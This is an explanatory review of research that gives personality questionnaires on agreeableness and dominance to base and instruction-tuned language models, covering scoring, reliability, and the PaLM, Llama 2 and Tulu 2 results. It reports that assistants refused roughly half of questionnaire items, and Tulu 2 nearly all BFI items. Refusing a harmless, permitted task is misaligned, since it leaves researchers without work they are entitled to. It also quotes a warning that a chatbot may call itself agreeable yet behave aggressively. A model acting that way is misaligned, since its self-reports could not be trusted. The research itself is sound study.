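# Personality Tests of Dominance and Agreeableness in Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models

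## What the tests measure and how a language model takes them

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, such as "I am talkative", that people rate for how well each one describes them. Psychologists combine the ratings into scores for a few traits, and these scores partly predict how people behave. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most studies test only finished chatbots, but some compare a chatbot with the raw text predictor it was trained from, to find out how training as an assistant affects the scores.

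Agreeableness and dominance are directly relevant to how an assistant treats its users. Agreeableness covers trust, altruism, compliance, modesty and sympathy. Dominance, the opposite of submissiveness, is the tendency to take charge, assert oneself and influence others.

### From text predictor to assistant

In the first stage of training, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write three more questions in the style of an exam paper, since both can follow a question on the web.

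Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which many papers call instruction tuning. The developer collects requests paired with good answers and continues the next-token training on those pairs, using almost the same method as before.

In preference tuning, people or another model choose the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to predict these choices, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second network and adjusts the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model as it was before this step.

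Some developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each training stage. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) could therefore follow one model from Meta's base Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), to a version called Tulu 2, first after SFT and then after DPO.

In this literature, "instruction-tuned model" usually means any assistant version of a model, whatever methods produced it. A base model and the instruction-tuned model made from it form a matched pair. Only comparing a matched pair isolates the effect of post-training, because unrelated models also differ in size, architecture and training text.

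### Agreeableness, dominance and the Big Five

The Big Five, the most widely used scheme in personality research, describes people on five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each trait has narrower parts called facets. Lee and colleagues list six for agreeableness: trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. Compliance here means giving way in a conflict instead of fighting back.

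The five traits do not include dominance, but extraversion covers most of it through the facet of assertiveness. Extraversion also includes facets that have little to do with taking charge, such as gregariousness and excitement seeking. Dominance is partly reflected in low agreeableness too, since domineering people tend to score low on modesty and compliance. It is also part of the Dark Triad, a set of three socially unwelcome traits (Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism), in which Lee and colleagues list dominance as a facet of narcissism.

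Unlike the Big Five, the interpersonal circumplex gives dominance its own dimension. It arranges social behavior in a circle, with one axis running from submissiveness to dominance and the other from coldness to warmth. Its questionnaires score eight segments of the circle, called octants. Agreeableness lies roughly between warm and submissive, and extraversion roughly between warm and dominant. A rise in a model's agreeableness score could therefore mean that its answers became friendlier, more yielding, or both, and the Big Five score alone is not enough to tell which.

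Three questionnaires recur in the studies:

- The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) has 44 short items. Just one of its eight extraversion items mentions assertiveness outright, so it is a poor instrument for dominance.
- The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, 60 for each trait, and does score the facets separately. Its assertiveness facet includes "take charge" and, in reverse, "wait for others to lead the way".
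- The Short Dark Triad (SD-3) has 27 items, nine of them on narcissism.

### How an item becomes a score

The BFI measures agreeableness with nine items, each rated from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The item "is helpful and unselfish with others" is forward-keyed, which means that agreeing indicates more agreeableness and the rating is the score. Agreeing with "tends to find fault with others" indicates less agreeableness, so this item is reverse-keyed and the scorer subtracts the rating from 6. A respondent who rates the first item 4 and the second 2 scores 4 on both. The trait score is the average of the nine item scores and runs from 1 to 5.

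Reverse-keyed items are meant to catch people who agree with everything. Five of the nine agreeableness items are forward-keyed and four are reverse-keyed, so a respondent who answers 5 throughout scores (5 × 5 + 4 × 1) / 9, or about 3.2. A respondent who picks numbers at random averages 3. Both look moderately agreeable, although their answers carry no information about how agreeable they are. The average score alone therefore can't separate a trait from this kind of response bias.

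### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. The commonest index is Cronbach's alpha, which asks whether the items of a scale rise and fall together across respondents:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. Alpha is zero when the items are uncorrelated, because the variance of the total then equals the sum of the item variances. It approaches 1 when the items are strongly correlated, which makes the variance of the total much larger than that sum. Alpha can also be negative, for instance when ratings of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items rise together, because recoding then makes the two sets negatively correlated.

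Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, is calculated from many respondents' answers, and a language model is only one respondent. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,250 respondents per model by placing 50 short self-descriptions before the test items (one begins "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli") and combining them with five wordings of the instruction and five of the answer scale. Other researchers define reliability differently. Lee and colleagues counted how often a model's answer changed when they paraphrased the question, altered the instructions or reversed the order of the options. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, so a model called reliable in one paper may not be reliable by another paper's measure.

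Validity concerns whether the test measures what it is supposed to. Serapio-García and colleagues checked three kinds:

- Convergent validity: two tests of the same trait agree, for example agreeableness on the IPIP-NEO and agreeableness on the BFI.
- Discriminant validity: tests of different traits agree much less. Their threshold was an average gap of at least 0.40 between the two sorts of correlation.
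- Criterion validity: the score relates to outside measures as theory predicts. In people, agreeableness goes with low aggression.

But their measure of aggression was itself a questionnaire, so a model that fills in both forms in a consistent style would pass, however it behaves in conversation. Predictive validity is the more demanding standard because the score has to predict behavior measured separately.

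### Putting an item to a base model

People taking a personality test read the instructions and tick a box. A base model is trained only to continue text. The usual reason for not asking it the questions directly, given in *Look at the Text* (2024), is that base models follow instructions so poorly that their output often can't be interpreted as an answer.

The researcher therefore writes a passage that a rating would naturally complete. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) uses a passage for base models that gives the scale and the statement, asks for a single number, and ends with the words "My rating is". The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The researcher can sample one token from these probabilities, as Han and colleagues did, or read the probabilities of "1" to "5" and ignore the rest.

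Suppose a model gives the ratings 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.10, with the remaining 0.30 going to tokens that are not ratings. One scoring method takes the most likely rating, which is 4 here. Serapio-García and colleagues used this method with Google's PaLM models. Another method rescales the five probabilities to sum to 1 and takes the weighted average, which is about 3.4. The two scores differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale, even though the model and the item are the same.

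An older approach uses free text instead of numerical answers. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) had base models such as GPT-2 continue freely from each of 50 questionnaire statements. A second program, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then classified the text by trait. The drawback is that the result depends on the classifier as well as the model.

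### Putting an item to an assistant

An instruction-tuned model takes input formatted as a conversation, so software puts the test item in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model then writes a reply. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, sorts the methods for getting a usable answer into three groups. The first reads token probabilities, as with a base model. The second, restricted generation, limits the reply to the permitted options through instructions and often through constrained decoding, in which the software blocks every token that is not a valid answer. The third, open generation, leaves the reply unrestricted and classifies the text afterward.

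Constrained decoding always produces a rating, even when the unconstrained reply would have begun by explaining that an AI has no personality. Such refusals are common with these questionnaires. Across eight instruction-tuned models, Lee and colleagues found that the models refused to answer 54 percent of BFI items when they could write freely, and 31 percent when the items were multiple-choice questions.

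### How the procedure can create a difference

If a study scores the base model from its probabilities and the assistant from its written replies, any gap between their scores could come from post-training or from the difference in method.

The second possibility is serious. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 opinion-survey questions to six instruction-tuned models, ten times each with the options shuffled, and compared the option with the highest first-token probability with the option the model then chose in writing. For Meta's Llama 2 Chat, the two disagreed 66 percent of the time at 7 billion parameters and 13 percent at 70 billion. Much of the mismatch came from refusals, and some came from replies that open with a pleasantry such as "Sure", where the first token carries no information about the answer. A sample answer in the prompt could also override the question.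 When the sample answer was "C", the largest Llama 2 model chose C about 85 percent of the time by the first-token measure.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison of eight methods on ten models, with 32 million simulated answers to political surveys. The models had to predict how particular people had answered. Switching from first-token probabilities to restricted choice raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by more than 0.2 on the two German election surveys but by almost nothing on a set of American attitude questions. Restricted choice also gave much more consistent answers when the researchers reversed the options or replaced them with letters. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the largest models scored 0.74 under restricted choice and 0.27 under first-token probabilities.

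Neither study included base models or personality items, so neither measured how large the artifact is in a before-and-after comparison of agreeableness, but their results make it hard to assume that it is small.

The chat template has its own effect on a model's output. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a demonstration in which fourteen models wrote metaphors about time with and without the template. With it, most outputs compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the metaphors were more varied and included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. Personality scores collected through the template may therefore look more uniform than the same model's scores from plain text.

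The obvious way to compare a base model fairly with its instruction-tuned version is to give both the same plain-text prompt and scoring rule. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, add a precaution that suits either kind of model: they present each item twice, with the scale running in opposite directions, and average the results. But people normally use the instruction-tuned model through a chat template, so a plain-text test doesn't measure it as people use it. Testing that model both with and without its template largely solves this problem. *As a Language Model* (2026) uses this design to study how models refer to themselves, and defends it as a way to separate the effects of the weights from those of the format. Personality studies could adopt it with little extra work.

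### Whose answer a base model gives

Even with a clean procedure, a base model's score is hard to interpret. When an assistant completes "My rating is", the rating could at least belong to a fairly stable character. A base model has learned from millions of writers, and the passage does not indicate which of them is filling in the form. Its probabilities over "1" to "5" are better understood as a forecast of what some writer would put there. If half the plausible writers would answer 5 and half would answer 1, the weighted average is 3, even though none of them is moderately agreeable.

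Karra and colleagues similarly treated the answers as a reflection of the training text. Small cues in the prompt can also narrow the range of speakers a base model might imitate. Han and colleagues used three opening lines with all their models, including "You are a helpful assistant", which gives a base model a strong hint about who is speaking.

The best evidence that base models track human answers comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a set of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript contains the instructions, what the participant saw, and every choice the participant made. They ran Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on these transcripts and recorded the probability each model assigned to the response the participant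 chose. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower score means a better prediction. A response that the model gave a probability of 50 percent scores 0.69, and one it gave 10 percent scores 2.30.

Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. Both are below 0.2, the conventional benchmark for a small effect, but the gap grew with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

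Binz and colleagues also considered two simpler explanations for the gap between base and post-trained models. Post-trained models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, which makes their predictions worse when people's answers vary. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because their top guess was also right less often than the base model's. The chat template didn't cause the gap either, because the main results use plain text for every model. Adding the template made the instruction-tuned models' predictions even worse.

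The result makes it reasonable to treat a base model's personality ratings as a rough forecast of human ratings, and to expect post-training to move the ratings away from that forecast. Psych-201 can't show how far they would move on agreeableness items, because it consists of tasks like judging whether a string of letters is a word or choosing between gambles, and includes participants' questionnaire scores only as background information. The domain closest to agreeableness is probably economic games, where people decide whether to cooperate. The gap was smallest there, at 0.06 compared with 0.18 for language tasks, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*.

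Binz and colleagues placed real information about each participant before the transcript, including age, nationality and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This barely changed the models' predictions of that person's choices, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 for both base and instruction-tuned models. In the simulated crowds that researchers use to compute reliability, a self-description may well change a model's answers, but there is little reason to think it makes the model answer as that person would.

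### Which models allow a comparison

A before-and-after test needs the "before", and only some developers publish it. The table covers the main model families in the personality studies.

| Developer | Base version open to outside researchers | Assistant version only |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5, smaller Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Largest Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models |
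| Mistral AI | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | |
| Allen Institute for AI | OLMo 2, Olmo 3 | |
| Google | Gemma | Gemini |
| OpenAI | GPT-2, GPT-3 | GPT-4o, GPT-OSS |
| Anthropic | None | Claude |

Google never released the base PaLM model, but Serapio-García and colleagues could test it because several of them worked at Google. They had no such access to OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they could measure only the finished assistant.

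Matched comparisons therefore exclude the leading commercial assistants, and what researchers know about how post-training affects personality scores comes from open models, mostly small and now fairly old. Cost also limits which open models researchers test. Meta published a base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, but Han and colleagues tested only the instruction-tuned version, and the largest models in their six matched pairs have 8 billion parameters.

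## The PaLM and Llama 2 tests: when questionnaire scores become reliable

Serapio-García and colleagues also compared six matched pairs, but their models have up to 70 billion parameters and include Google's unreleased PaLM. They first posted the study in 2023, and the final version, covering 18 models, came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025, according to Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025). The study is still the most careful attempt to show that questionnaires written for people can work on language models.

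The base models failed nearly every check of reliability and validity, while most of the instruction-tuned models passed most of them. The results support the conclusion that post-training enables a model to use the character description in its prompt when it answers the questionnaire, but they don't show that post-training gives the model a personality.

### A population made from prompts

Each prompt began with an instruction to respond in a way that matched a short self-description, such as that of a bearded truck driver who lives on a farm and likes rap music. A lead-in such as "Considering the statement" followed, then the questionnaire item and the answer scale. Each of the 1,250 simulated respondents answered all the items in the IPIP-NEO and BFI, plus 75 from questionnaires on aggression, mood, values and creativity. The total was 419 items per respondent, or 523,750 answers per model.

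The researchers gave the model each item separately, with no record of its earlier answers. Because it couldn't refer to those answers, any consistency had to come from the prompt or the model itself. The researchers also used the same 1,250 combinations of description and wording for every questionnaire, so they could pair the truck driver's agreeableness score on the IPIP-NEO with the same truck driver's score on the BFI. They required a convergent correlation of at least 0.60 across all such pairs.

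The descriptions mostly concern jobs, pets, food and family. A few hint at personality (one person is "usually very shy"), but the model usually has to guess traits such as agreeableness from details like being vegan or loving country music. There are only 50 descriptions, each repeated 25 times with slightly different wording. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledged that this is not the random variation between individuals that a conventional factor analysis needs. The effective number of respondents is probably closer to 50 than to 1,250.

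### Results for the six pairs

The table shows the figures before and after instruction tuning. Alpha is for the IPIP-NEO agreeableness scale, and the other two columns are averages over the five traits. The gap is the difference between same-trait and different-trait correlations, and its threshold was 0.40.

| Matched pair | Alpha, agreeableness | Convergent correlation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
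| PaLM 62B, Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.67 → 0.95 | 0.05 → 0.87 | −0.24 → 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B, Chat | 0.03 → 0.85 | −0.01 → 0.59 | −0.03 → 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B, Chat | 0.07 → 0.92 | −0.01 → 0.82 | −0.05 → 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B, Chat | 0.02 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.80 | −0.02 → 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 0.03 → 0.31 | 0.03 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.09 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, Instruct | 0.11 → 0.90 or more | 0.04 → 0.80 | 0.01 → 0.40 |

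Instruction-tuned models did better than base models even when they were much smaller. Llama 2-Chat 7B had an alpha of 0.85 for agreeableness, compared with 0.02 for the base Llama 2 70B. Flan-PaLM 8B had a convergent validity of 0.69, compared with 0.05 for the base PaLM 62B. Among instruction-tuned models, though, size helped considerably, and the best results came from Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, each with an average convergent correlation of 0.90.

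Instruction tuning did not always make scores reliable. Mistral 7B Instruct improved on its base model but still fell far short of the required 0.70. Discriminant validity was the hardest check. Both smaller Llama 2-Chat models failed it, and Llama 2-Chat 70B was borderline, with a gap of 0.39 in the paper's main summary and 0.42 in its detailed results.

To test criterion validity, the researchers correlated agreeableness with four scales of an aggression questionnaire. The base Llama 2 models and base Mixtral did not show the expected negative correlation, but their instruction-tuned versions showed it at moderate to excellent strength. Among the PaLM models, size mattered more than tuning, and even the base PaLM 62B did well. Yet that model's scores on the two personality questionnaires were almost unrelated on average, so passing this check is weak evidence that a model's scores are reliable.

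Post-training also changed the scores themselves. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral scored higher on agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, and lower on neuroticism, as one would expect from training a model to be a pleasant assistant. But an alpha of 0.02 means the base model's score carries almost no information about agreeableness, so there is no meaningful baseline for measuring the rise.

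### Why PaLM's reliability measures disagreed

Alpha has known weaknesses, so the study also used two other measures of reliability. McDonald's omega fits a statistical model in which one underlying factor drives all the items, and lets some items reflect it more than others. Guttman's lambda-6 uses the remaining items to predict each item in turn:

λ6 = 1 − (sum of the prediction-error variances / variance of the total score)

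The reliability measures roughly agreed for most models, but not for the base PaLM 62B. On conscientiousness, its alpha was −0.55, while its lambda-6 was 0.93 and its omega was 1.00. On agreeableness, the figures were 0.67, 0.99 and 1.00.

Serapio-García and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The model may have given some items the same extreme rating whatever description it was given, which lowers alpha but not omega, because omega allows items to contribute unequally. Or it may have misread some items, so that a scale meant to measure one trait measured several things.

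The coefficients suggest a third possibility, that the answers followed a strong pattern that didn't reflect conscientiousness. With 60 items, an alpha of −0.55 and a lambda-6 of 0.93 imply that the other 59 items predicted about 95 percent of the variation in a typical item. Yet the total score varied less than it would have if the items had been unrelated. Both can be true if, for instance, one wording of the answer scale raises the ratings of "organized" and "disorganized" items alike.

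For the base Llama 2 models, the same calculation for agreeableness gives only about 5 percent, which is what 59 unrelated items would predict by chance in a sample of 1,250. The scores were therefore unreliable for at least two different reasons. PaLM's answers were highly regular but had little to do with the traits, while Llama 2's agreeableness answers were close to noise.

### Setting a trait by prompt

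If a questionnaire measures agreeableness, making a model more agreeable should raise its score. Serapio-García and colleagues tested this on twelve instruction-tuned models, leaving out the base models because their scores were too unreliable.

The researchers compiled 104 adjectives, each tied to the low or high end of a trait. For agreeableness, the pairs include unkind and kind, uncooperative and cooperative, and self-important and humble. They added qualifiers to make nine levels, from "extremely unkind" through "a bit unkind" and "neither unkind nor kind" to "extremely kind". Each prompt combined one of the 50 descriptions with all the adjectives for one trait at one level, which made 2,250 prompts across the five traits.

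The scores followed the prompts closely. Between the lowest and highest prompted levels, the median agreeableness score on the five-point scale rose from 1.07 to 4.66 for GPT-4o, from 1.37 to 4.41 for Llama 2-Chat 70B, and only from 2.33 to 3.27 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

Prompts controlled the traits less well when they set all five to extremes at once. The range for agreeableness in Llama 2-Chat 70B narrowed to 2.42–3.62, while extraversion kept most of its range. The adjective lists may partly explain this, because they count "angry" and "irritable" as markers of neuroticism. A prompt for high neuroticism and high agreeableness therefore describes someone who is both extremely irritable and extremely kind.

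This scheme has no separate list of adjectives for dominance. The extraversion prompt contains "bold" and "assertive", but also "talkative", "energetic" and "adventurous", and a higher score could come from any of these.

The researchers then looked for the same traits in text the models wrote. They gave the strongest model of each family (Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o) the same 2,250 prompts, but replaced the test items with a request for 20 Facebook status updates. For the three models not made by Google, they repeated this 25 times, aiming for 1.125 million updates per model. They scored the updates with Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained to predict personality from people's social media posts.

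Questionnaire scores and text scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. For agreeableness, the level set in the prompt correlated with the text score at between 0.77 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.89 for GPT-4o. Flan-PaLM wrote "I hate people" over and over when told to be extremely disagreeable, and wrote about honesty and cooking for the family when told to be extremely agreeable.

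### How much the posts prove

The PaLM and Llama 2 tests are the strongest case for using human inventories on models, mainly because the researchers tested the inventories in ways that could have shown them to be unreliable. They set numerical thresholds taken from human testing, compared the results of two questionnaires, and checked the scores against text that the model wrote. Gates Cambridge notes that earlier studies often gave a model the entire questionnaire at once, so each answer depended on the ones before. Other researchers now build on the framework. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), which simulates social networks populated by language models, cites it as evidence that researchers can induce target trait levels and recover them with a test, but cautions that such a trait may not last through a long interaction.

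I don't think the posts support as much as the 0.67 suggests.

The two sets of scores share a cause because the same adjectives appeared in both prompts. The prompt for status updates also told the model to "reflect the person's character and description". A model that follows instructions and is given the description "extremely unkind" will rate itself as unkind and write unkind posts, regardless of how it behaves without an assigned character.

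The comparison with people is also uneven, because a wider spread of scores tends to produce a larger correlation. The prompts give the models scores from extremely low to extremely high, while most people score in the middle.

The experiment shows that large instruction-tuned models can carry a described trait from one task to another, but not that a model's ordinary score, with no adjectives in the prompt, predicts its ordinary behavior. Han and colleagues later found that persona prompts could change a model's answers without a matching change in its behavior. In remarks published by Gates Cambridge, Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks given the same prompts.

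### What a base model's low reliability means

Suppose a base model gives each agreeableness item a fixed rating, whichever description precedes it, and so scores 4 every time. Its disposition could not be more stable, but alpha is undefined because nothing varies. If each answer included a little random noise, alpha would be near zero. Reliability in this design therefore depends on whether the descriptions raise and lower the answers together, so a model that ignores them fails the reliability test however steady its own tendency is.

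Something like this may have happened with PaLM 62B. On each BFI trait, its 25th, 50th and 75th percentile scores were identical, so at least half of the simulated respondents got the same score.

Base models are likely to fail at this format because the prompt tells them to play a person and then asks for a rating, without giving any completed examples to continue. Serapio-García and colleagues suspected that the gains came from the same abilities that improve instruction following and reading comprehension.

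Evidence from another kind of survey supports the same conclusion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census questionnaire. Americans split almost evenly on the question about their sex and mostly answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but the base models spread their probability over the options to a similar degree for both questions. They also favored whichever answer was labeled "A". When the researchers averaged over all orders of the options, the base models' answers became nearly uniform.

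These were questions of fact with lettered options, so the result doesn't transfer directly to ratings of statements like "I am talkative". But it shows that a base model's survey answers can depend on the layout and hardly at all on the question. When Binz and colleagues gave models full transcripts of experiments, base models predicted human choices better than their post-trained versions did, so a lack of knowledge about people doesn't explain the failure.

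A base model may have a stable level of agreeableness that this questionnaire fails to measure, a different level for each kind of text it continues, or no level at all. The low alpha is compatible with all three, and the study can't show which is true because only instruction-tuned models wrote the status updates.

### What high reliability leaves open

An alpha of 0.92 can come from weakly correlated items, because alpha rises with the length of the test and each IPIP-NEO trait has 60 items. At that length, items with similar variances need an average correlation of only about 0.16 to produce an alpha of 0.92, and about 0.04 to reach the 0.70 threshold. Any weak influence shared by all the items can produce such correlations, even one unrelated to agreeableness. Response bias can be such an influence, and *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement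 Artifact* (2026) argues against reading the scores as psychological profiles.

In Llama 2-Chat 13B, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.82, but scores for different traits still correlated at 0.54. A general tendency to describe some characters favorably and others unfavorably would produce much of this overlap between traits. The larger models separated the traits better, with different-trait correlations of 0.39 for Flan-PaLM 540B and 0.42 for GPT-4o.

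Factor analysis tests this more directly by checking whether the items fall into the same five groups as they do in people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gave models many different personas and found that the five groups did not appear. The models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Serapio-García and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis and found that over 72 percent of the items fell into the expected group for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but under 45 percent did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, even though Mixtral had comfortably passed the reliability and convergent checks.

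Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, argue that shifting a model's average score in the intended direction is too easy a test, and that simulated respondents should reproduce the way human answers vary together. Persona prompts reproduced this pattern only weakly. Training small add-on modules for two instruction-tuned models on 15,775 people's answers roughly doubled the match to the human factor structure on items held out of training. Persona prompts might work better in larger models, since these two had 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and the structure in Serapio-García's data was clearest in the largest models. For the small open models that make up most matched pairs, a high alpha is weak evidence that the agreeableness scale measures agreeableness.

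## TRAIT and Tulu 2: which training stage changes agreeableness

Lee and colleagues built TRAIT, a test in which each item presents an everyday problem and four possible suggestions. The score depends on which suggestion the model prefers, so the model doesn't have to describe itself. They used the test to track Llama 2 7B through both stages of its conversion into Tulu 2. Agreeableness rose during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and hardly changed during direct preference optimization (DPO).

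The Tulu 2 result is clear, but it doesn't show that preference tuning has the same effect in all models. In a second model family, reported in the same paper's appendix, SFT left agreeableness unchanged and DPO lowered it.

### From 71 statements to 8,000 situations

TRAIT starts from the 71 items of the BFI and the SD-3. GPT-4 expanded them into 1,600 more specific descriptions, 200 for each of eight traits. For example, "I'm outgoing and sociable" led to a description of someone who prefers sociable hobbies to quiet ones.

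For each description, the researchers drew 20 events at random from ATOMIC10×, a database of 6.45 million everyday situations and their likely consequences. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant events and turned each into a short first-person story with a question. It also wrote four answers to each question, two suited to a person high in the trait and two to a person low in it. This produced 8,000 questions, 1,000 per trait.

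In one agreeableness question, Areah feels anxious at a support group and asks to hold the narrator's hands. The two high-agreeableness options are to hold Areah's hands gently and to take them with a reassuring smile. The two low-agreeableness options are to offer to listen but suggest breathing techniques, and to recommend a stress ball.

TRAIT scores each question by reading the model's probabilities for the letters A to D under two arrangements of the answer options. The high-trait options are A and C in the first arrangement and B and D in the second. TRAIT averages each option's two probabilities and takes the option with the highest average as the model's choice. The trait score is the percentage of questions where the model chooses a high-trait option.

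Suppose the averages are 0.35 for holding Areah's hands, 0.10 for the smile, 0.30 for the breathing techniques and 0.25 for the stress ball. The model scores "high" on this item because holding Areah's hands has the largest average, even though the two low options together have a probability of 0.55. Random answers produce a trait score of about 50. A model that favors the letter A also shows no clear preference between high and low options, because A is the label of a high option once and a low option once.

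To check the items, two graduate students in psychology-related fields judged whether the options in a sample of 200 items were high or low on the trait, and their judgments matched the labels 97.5 percent of the time. This shows that the labels are easy to recognize, but some are debatable. For example, when the narrator wants to tell a close friend about romantic feelings, saying so directly is labeled as low agreeableness, although straightforwardness is a facet of agreeableness.

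In this format, a high agreeableness score shows that the model recommends kind and considerate actions. It doesn't measure whether the model trusts the user or gives way in an argument.

### Refusals and sensitivity to wording

TRAIT's clearest advantage over the questionnaires is that models answer it more often. The table shows averages over eight instruction-tuned models and uses only the Big Five part of TRAIT.

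| Percent of items | BFI | IPIP-NEO | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, free text | 53.9 | 49.5 | 3.1 |
| Refused, multiple choice | 30.8 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Answer changed across three instruction wordings | 37.2 | 44.5 | 31.6 |
| Answer changed when the options switched places | 62.0 | 62.3 | 33.5 |
| Answer changed when the question was paraphrased | 22.9 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

The Tulu 2 comparison would have been nearly impossible with the BFI. After DPO, Tulu 2 refused at least 95 percent of BFI items under every instruction wording, but no more than 19 percent of TRAIT items. Reversing the answer scale changed 89 percent of the SFT model's BFI answers, while switching the options changed 27 percent of its TRAIT answers.

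TRAIT's answers are no more stable under paraphrase than the questionnaires' answers, though, and a third of them still change with the order of the options. Answers also vary across the five situations based on the same description. For agreeableness, models split three to two on 52 percent of the descriptions, compared with about 63 percent if each answer were a coin flip. Lee and colleagues interpret the variation across situations as sensitivity to context, as in people, but some of it could be noise.

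All eight models in the reliability tests were instruction-tuned, so the table doesn't show how steady TRAIT is for base models. The detailed scores suggest it can be quite unsteady. The base Gemma 2B's agreeableness score ranged from 49 to 74 across three wordings of the instructions.

### Assistants compared with base models

Lee and colleagues first compared five assistants with four base models. The assistants averaged 78.3 on agreeableness, against 66.7 for the base models, but they scored lower on extraversion (32.8 against 46.9), the Dark Triad (9.3 against 27.0) and openness. By contrast, Han and colleagues found that openness rose after post-training, and Serapio-García's team found that extraversion rose in its Llama 2 questionnaires.

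Only Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B appear in both the base and assistant groups, and the Mistral versions don't match (0.1 for the base model, 0.2 for the assistant). The comparison includes GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude only as assistants, and Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B only as base models.

Post-training made little difference to agreeableness in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Across the three wordings, the average score rose from 71.5 to 76.6 for Llama and fell from 73.8 to 72.4 for Mistral. Much of the 11.6-point gap between the groups therefore comes from which models each group includes, especially GPT-4 and Claude, which scored 86 and 87.

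The appendix allows three more comparisons, and these show larger gains:

- Llama 2 7B rose from 53.2 to 76.2 in Meta's own chat version.
- Gemma 2B rose from 58.5 to 70.5.
- OLMo 7B rose from 55.7 to 66.7.

The five small assistants all score between 67 and 77, so the size of the gain depends mostly on the base model's score. The base models with the largest gains had scores fairly close to 50, which is what random answers would produce. They may have been less inclined to recommend kindness, or they may have been bad at multiple-choice questions.

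Lee and colleagues also found that agreeableness on TRAIT correlated above 0.9 with some common benchmarks across a small set of base and instruction-tuned models. They take this as evidence that personality scores have predictive power, but the correlation is equally consistent with low scores partly reflecting low ability.

### Tulu 2 stage by stage

The cleaner test compares training stages within one model family. The Allen Institute for AI made Tulu 2 by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on Tulu2Mix, a collection of instructions and answers, and then applying DPO with UltraFeedback, a public set of preferred and rejected answers. The table also shows a second sequence from the appendix, in which Mistral 7B was fine-tuned into an SFT model and then trained with DPO to produce the assistant Zephyr. All scores are averages over three instruction wordings.

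| Model | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Narcissism | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base) | 53.2 | 55.1 | 42.1 | 33.9 |
| Tulu 2 after SFT | 76.0 | 35.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 |
| Tulu 2 after DPO | 75.4 | 35.0 | 8.6 | 22.0 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 73.8 | 41.3 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 73.7 | 35.3 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 67.2 | 35.2 | 13.4 | 40.0 |

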